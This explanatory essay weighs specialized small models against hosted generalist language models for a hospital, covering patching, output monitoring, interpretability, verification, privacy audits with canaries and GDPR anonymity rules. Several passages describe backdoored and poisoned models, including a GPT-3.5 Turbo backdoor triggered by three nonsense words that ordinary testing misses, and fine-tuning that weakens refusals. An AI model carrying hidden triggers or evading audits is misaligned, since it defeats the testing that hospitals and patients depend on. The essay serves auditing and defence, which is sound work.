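Specialized models are harder to patch. When the original developer releases a safer version, the hospital has to fine-tune it for each task and test the results. With three training runs per task, that means testing 30 models. The developer also can't recall the old version. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report (2025), which warns that nobody can withdraw all copies of a model once the public can download it. A hospital that misses the announcement could keep using a model with a well-known weakness for years.

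The provider of a hosted generalist can fix a flaw for all its customers with one update. It can also detect an attack on some customers and block it before it reaches most of the others, whereas a hospital that runs its own models sees only the attacks on itself. However, an update could change how the generalist handles one of a hospital's tasks, so a hospital that uses the generalist should retest all ten tasks whenever the model changes.

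An attacker can spend months looking for one weakness in a widely used model and then use it against thousands of organizations. A hospital's private specialized model is a less valuable target, and an attacker may not know what it was trained to do. These advantages are smaller if the model is based on a popular open-weight model, because attackers can practise their attacks on the public version.

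Specialists may be easier to monitor because each one has a small range of normal behaviour. If a sorting model should produce only "urgent" or "routine", software can reject anything else and alert someone. A suspicious answer is much harder to define for an assistant that writes letters, searches records and answers questions. Still, this depends on the task, and the same software could limit a generalist to those two words.

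The hospital can therefore use one generalist and still separate the tasks by giving each its own account, permissions and output checks. An attacker who hijacks the model while it sorts referrals then can't reach the payroll system. The hospital would have one model to update and ten sets of permissions to maintain. A weakness in the model would still affect every task, but an attacker would have to exploit it separately through each account.

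## Are small models easier to audit?

Some audits take fewer resources on a small model, especially those that involve retraining it or tracing its internal calculations. The difficulty of inspecting training data or testing behaviour usually depends more on the breadth of the data and the task than on the number of parameters. Nobody can yet prove much about how a language model of any practical size will behave.

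The cost of each kind of audit grows in its own way:

| What the auditor does | How cost grows with the number of parameters | What else affects the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects the training data | It doesn't, for a given dataset | The amount of text, and whether the developer releases it |
| Tests behaviour | Each test costs roughly in proportion | The range of possible inputs and acceptable answers |
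| Examines internal workings | For some experiments, with the square of the number of components | The model's design, and access to its weights |
| Proves a property | In the worst case, the work doubles with each added neuron | The range of inputs that the proof has to cover |

### Reading the training data

The Munich researchers fine-tuned a model on 26,306 hospital discharge summaries. One person spending two minutes on each could read them all in about 22 working weeks, and software could search them for phone numbers or suspicious phrases much faster. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would take a person reading 500 tokens a minute without stopping almost 1,000 years to read.

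A small model can have a large training set. VaultGemma has one-thirteenth as many parameters as that model, but Google drew its training text from a collection 50 times larger.

Most small specialized models also start from a pretrained model whose developer hasn't released the training text. Meta and Google publish the weights of Llama and Gemma, for example, but outsiders can't search the text used to train them. The hospital can therefore read the data from the last stage of its model's training, but almost none of the rest.

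Fully open models, such as the Pythia and OLMo 2 families, come with their training data. An auditor can search that data for a patient's name or a suspected backdoor trigger, although an exact search would miss a paraphrase. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is therefore easier to audit this way than a 1-billion-parameter Llama, whose training data is not public.

Even without the training text, an auditor may be able to find out which models a downloaded model was derived from. CNIL's *AI* (2026), an announcement from the French data protection regulator, describes Genmod, a tool that traces the ancestors and descendants of open-weight models. If researchers find that one model has memorized personal data, the tool can identify others that may have inherited it. Genmod relies on public information from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so it can't show undisclosed connections.

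### Testing behaviour

A model that sorts referrals into "urgent" and "routine" is fairly easy to test on ordinary letters. The hospital collects letters that doctors have already sorted and counts the model's mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting 3,000 randomly chosen letters right would be

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 letters, the hospital can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%, as long as future letters resemble the sample. The calculation is the same for a model of any size. Each test costs less with a small model, but the hospital could run the same test on a frontier generalist used only for this job. If the generalist also writes letters and searches records, the hospital has to test those tasks too, and someone has to judge the letters it writes.

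An attacker can deliberately choose a letter that ordinary testing would miss. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, and one of them might contain the trigger for a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model looked almost normal until they added three nonsense words to the requests. Testing every kind of letter the hospital expects would not have found those words.

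### Examining internal workings

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They often look for a circuit, a small group of components that does one job. To find one, they switch components off or replace their outputs and see whether the answer changes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that nearly all such methods need direct access to the weights and internal calculations. Outsiders can use these methods on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, but not on a closed frontier model unless its developer grants access.

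Large models are hard to audit even with access. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), the work in these replacement experiments grows with the square of the number of components, so a model with ten times as many components would take 100 times as much work. The paper concludes that methods for analysing circuits don't yet scale to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

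Below that size, a model's design may matter more than its parameter count. Attention heads move information between positions in a text. In some models each head has its own copy of certain calculations, while in many newer ones groups of heads share them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines three types of circuit in six models. In models with shared calculations, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly disabled the circuits. In models of similar size without sharing, they were more spread out and harder to isolate.

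In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), model size accounted for 92.3% of the variation in how circuits functioned, but the paper covers only five models, too few to separate the effect of size from that of design. Two of them, with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, had internal networks with similar numbers of connections, and their circuits functioned similarly despite their difference in size.

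Size would matter less if auditors could study a small model and apply the findings to a large one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. One of the things they transferred was the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's internal numbers that makes it more likely to refuse. They ran the same prompts through two models and fitted a formula that converts one model's internal numbers into the other's. Then they converted the first model's refusal direction, added it to the second model, and measured how often that model refused harmless requests. They scored the transfer by

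recovery = (refusals with the converted direction − refusals with none) ÷ (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals with none)

Fitting the formula on ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 102%, so the converted directions worked as well as the models' own. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama had 101% of the native effect in a 70-billion-parameter one, while random directions had almost none. Adding suitable prompts also improved the conversion of a direction that helps pick out correct answers, raising recovery from 16% to 88% on one set of science questions.

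These are single directions, which are much simpler than a chain of reasoning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), different models' internal patterns were similar before the models reached an answer (0.875 on a scale from 0 to 1) but much less so afterwards (0.274). The paper predicts that findings about how models process their input will carry over to other models, but that findings about late-stage reasoning mostly won't. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that circuits from smaller models partly predicted those in larger ones, though results were worse for harder pairs of models.

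*Position* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have to release small "analog" versions of their models for outsiders to study. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest this could be useful for simple properties. But they had to run prompts through both models to fit the formula, so someone with access to the large model would still have to check each finding.

### Proving a property

A neural network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output. If it can't, it may find an input that produces an unacceptable output, or it may run out of time.

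Suppose a tiny network decides whether a patient is urgent from x, the number of degrees by which the patient's temperature exceeds 37 °C. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its calculation comes out negative:

a = max(0, 4x − 2)

b = max(0, 3x − 3)

score = a − b

The network marks the patient as urgent if the score is above zero. The hospital wants proof that it does so for every temperature from 38 to 39 °C (x from 1 to 2). Testing 38.1, 38.2 and so on can't rule out a mistake at a temperature in between.

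The verifier calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Over the whole range, a is between 2 and 6 and b is between 0 and 3. The score must therefore be between 2 − 3 = −1 and 6 − 0 = 6. This doesn't prove the rule, because −1 would mean "routine". But a is lowest at 38 °C and b is highest at 39 °C, so no patient could have both values at once. The verifier can get tighter limits by splitting the range:

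| Temperature | a | b | Limits on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 to 38.5 °C | 2 to 4 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 4 |
| 38.5 to 39 °C | 4 to 6 | 1.5 to 3 | 1 to 4.5 |

Both lower limits are above zero, so the network marks every patient in the range as urgent. (The actual score is x + 1, which runs from 2 to 3.) The proof doesn't show that "urgent" is the right decision, and it doesn't cover a patient at 39.1 °C.

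Splitting more inputs quickly increases the computation required. Halving the range of one input creates two cases, but halving the ranges of 100 inputs creates about 10^30. Each neuron can also be on or off, so 64 neurons have up to 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, combinations. Good verifiers rule out many combinations at once, but the worst case remains difficult.

An annual competition gives an idea of the sizes that researchers are working on. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks entered as test problems. These are three of them:

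| Network | Parameters | How many times larger a 1-billion-parameter model is |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | 250,000 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 13,000 to 15,000 |
| Largest image classifier | 138 million | 7 |

The last row makes language models look closer to being verifiable than they are. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that a verifier could handle it, and some of the tasks for the largest network changed only one pixel of an image. The vision transformers are closer in design to language models, but they had only two or three layers, and the verifiers had to consider only tiny changes in the brightness of particular images. The sentence classifier takes 30 numbers as input, so another program has to turn the sentence into numbers first, and a proof about the classifier doesn't cover that program.

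Proofs about the software that runs a network are even harder, because computers round their calculations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) finds that tools that account for rounding reach their limit at networks with roughly 64 to 512 neurons.

A hospital would also struggle to define the property it wants mathematically. "The letter doesn't reveal anything the employer shouldn't know" is harder to formalize than "the score is above zero." The hospital could more easily get guarantees about the software that filters the model's output or, through differential privacy, about how training treats each record.

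### Planting records and retraining

A hospital can measure how much its fine-tuned model leaks by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) points out that staff can inspect canaries without compromising anyone's privacy. They can also repeat a canary to measure how much a secret leaks when several records share it, without putting real patients at greater risk.

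*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes one such design. The researchers took texts containing an email address or phone number, called canaries, and trained a model to complete the missing value. They used 800 canaries at six levels of repetition, which made 8,450 training examples. They kept another 1,000, built the same way, out of training. If the model predicts the values it was trained on better than the held-out ones, it has memorized something about them.

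A hospital can use the same method to check a claim of differential privacy. Suppose it plants 200 canaries in the training data and holds back 200 similar ones. An attack labels 40 of the planted canaries and 2 of the others as training data, rates of 20% and 1%. With ε = 2, the first rate should be at most about 7.4 times the second, leaving aside δ and chance variation. It is 20 times the second, which suggests a mistake in the training software or the privacy calculation. A ratio below 7.4 wouldn't prove the claim, because a better attack might still exceed the limit.

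The result also depends on the canaries. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests for leaks of private records placed in a model's prompt, uses random characters, rare words and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west" as canaries. A random string is easy to recognize, but it looks nothing like a discharge summary. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that its canary measurements do not guarantee privacy for natural records.

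An auditor can also measure how a real record affects a model by retraining the model many times with and without that record, as in the LiRA attack. If the Munich summaries averaged 1,000 tokens each, fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.6 × 10^17 operations. One hundred such runs would take less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to pretrain VaultGemma. An 8-billion-parameter model would need eight times as much computation, which many organizations could still afford. Repeating a frontier model's pretraining 100 times is infeasible, and few organizations could afford to do it even for VaultGemma.

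*LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) shows that a very small audit can require little computing power. Mivule used one ordinary computer without a graphics processor to fine-tune an 82-million-parameter model on invented clinical records, both without differential privacy and with it at several settings. Private training reduced an attacker's advantage over guessing by 71.5%. The privately trained model also predicted general text better, but mainly because the non-private version had overfitted a narrow dataset.

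Mivule proposes adjusting ε and retraining until both privacy and performance are acceptable. That loop may never end if no setting satisfies both, and every run on real patients' records uses more of the privacy budget.

### When can a model count as anonymous?

In the EU, audit results can help decide whether the main privacy law, the GDPR, applies to the model itself. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. For it to qualify, the likelihood of each of the following must be insignificant, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

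- extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not

This must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average leak rate isn't enough. A model whose purpose is to supply personal data from its training set can't qualify. The EDPB allows regulators to expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can reach, which may help a hospital that keeps its model in-house. But the hospital must also consider people who might obtain the model without permission. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

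The EDPB also tells regulators to look for documents showing who tested the model and how, along with the ratio of training data to parameters. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) treats having many parameters relative to the data as a warning sign and suggests using a smaller model. For the Munich summaries, a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion would improve the ratio eightfold but still leave about 38 parameters per token of fine-tuning text.

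The CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need attack tests. In its example, a hospital fine-tunes a language model on medical reports and finds that simple queries extract personal data from the pretraining text. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can test stronger attacks to find out. The GDPR applies to a model that fails, with duties such as keeping it secure and informing the people concerned, but failing doesn't make the model illegal.

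The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) add a comparison that suits small models. If someone can use a model to infer a patient's diagnosis, the hospital can try the same inference on a model trained without that patient's records. If it works equally well on both, it comes from general patterns and not from the patient's data. The training sets with and without the patient's records are the D and D′ in the definition of differential privacy. Because training is random, the hospital would have to train each version several times, which is practical for a small fine-tuned model but not for a frontier generalist's pretraining. The draft also accepts other evidence, such as tracing how the inference arose.

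The consultation on the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR, and the member states want to keep its current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

### Who checks the model?

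Frontier generalists usually come with a system card, a report in which the developer describes its safety tests. Outsiders also test these models on a scale that few organizations could match, as in the prompt-injection competition organized by Dziemian and colleagues. Researchers also study popular small models such as Llama a lot, partly because anyone can download them.

When a hospital fine-tunes a model, the new version gets only the tests that the hospital arranges. The original model's test results may no longer apply, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On the other hand, a frontier developer chooses which test results to publish, and its system card won't show how well the model sorts the hospital's referrals.

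Smaller organizations may also lack the expertise for a privacy audit. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) says that research on attacks is scattered and that much of the published code needs considerable work before a company can use it. The regulator and three French partners are building a shared library of tests, which CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organizations to try. A library like this could reduce the cost of an audit, but someone at the hospital would still have to rerun the tests after each round of fine-tuning.
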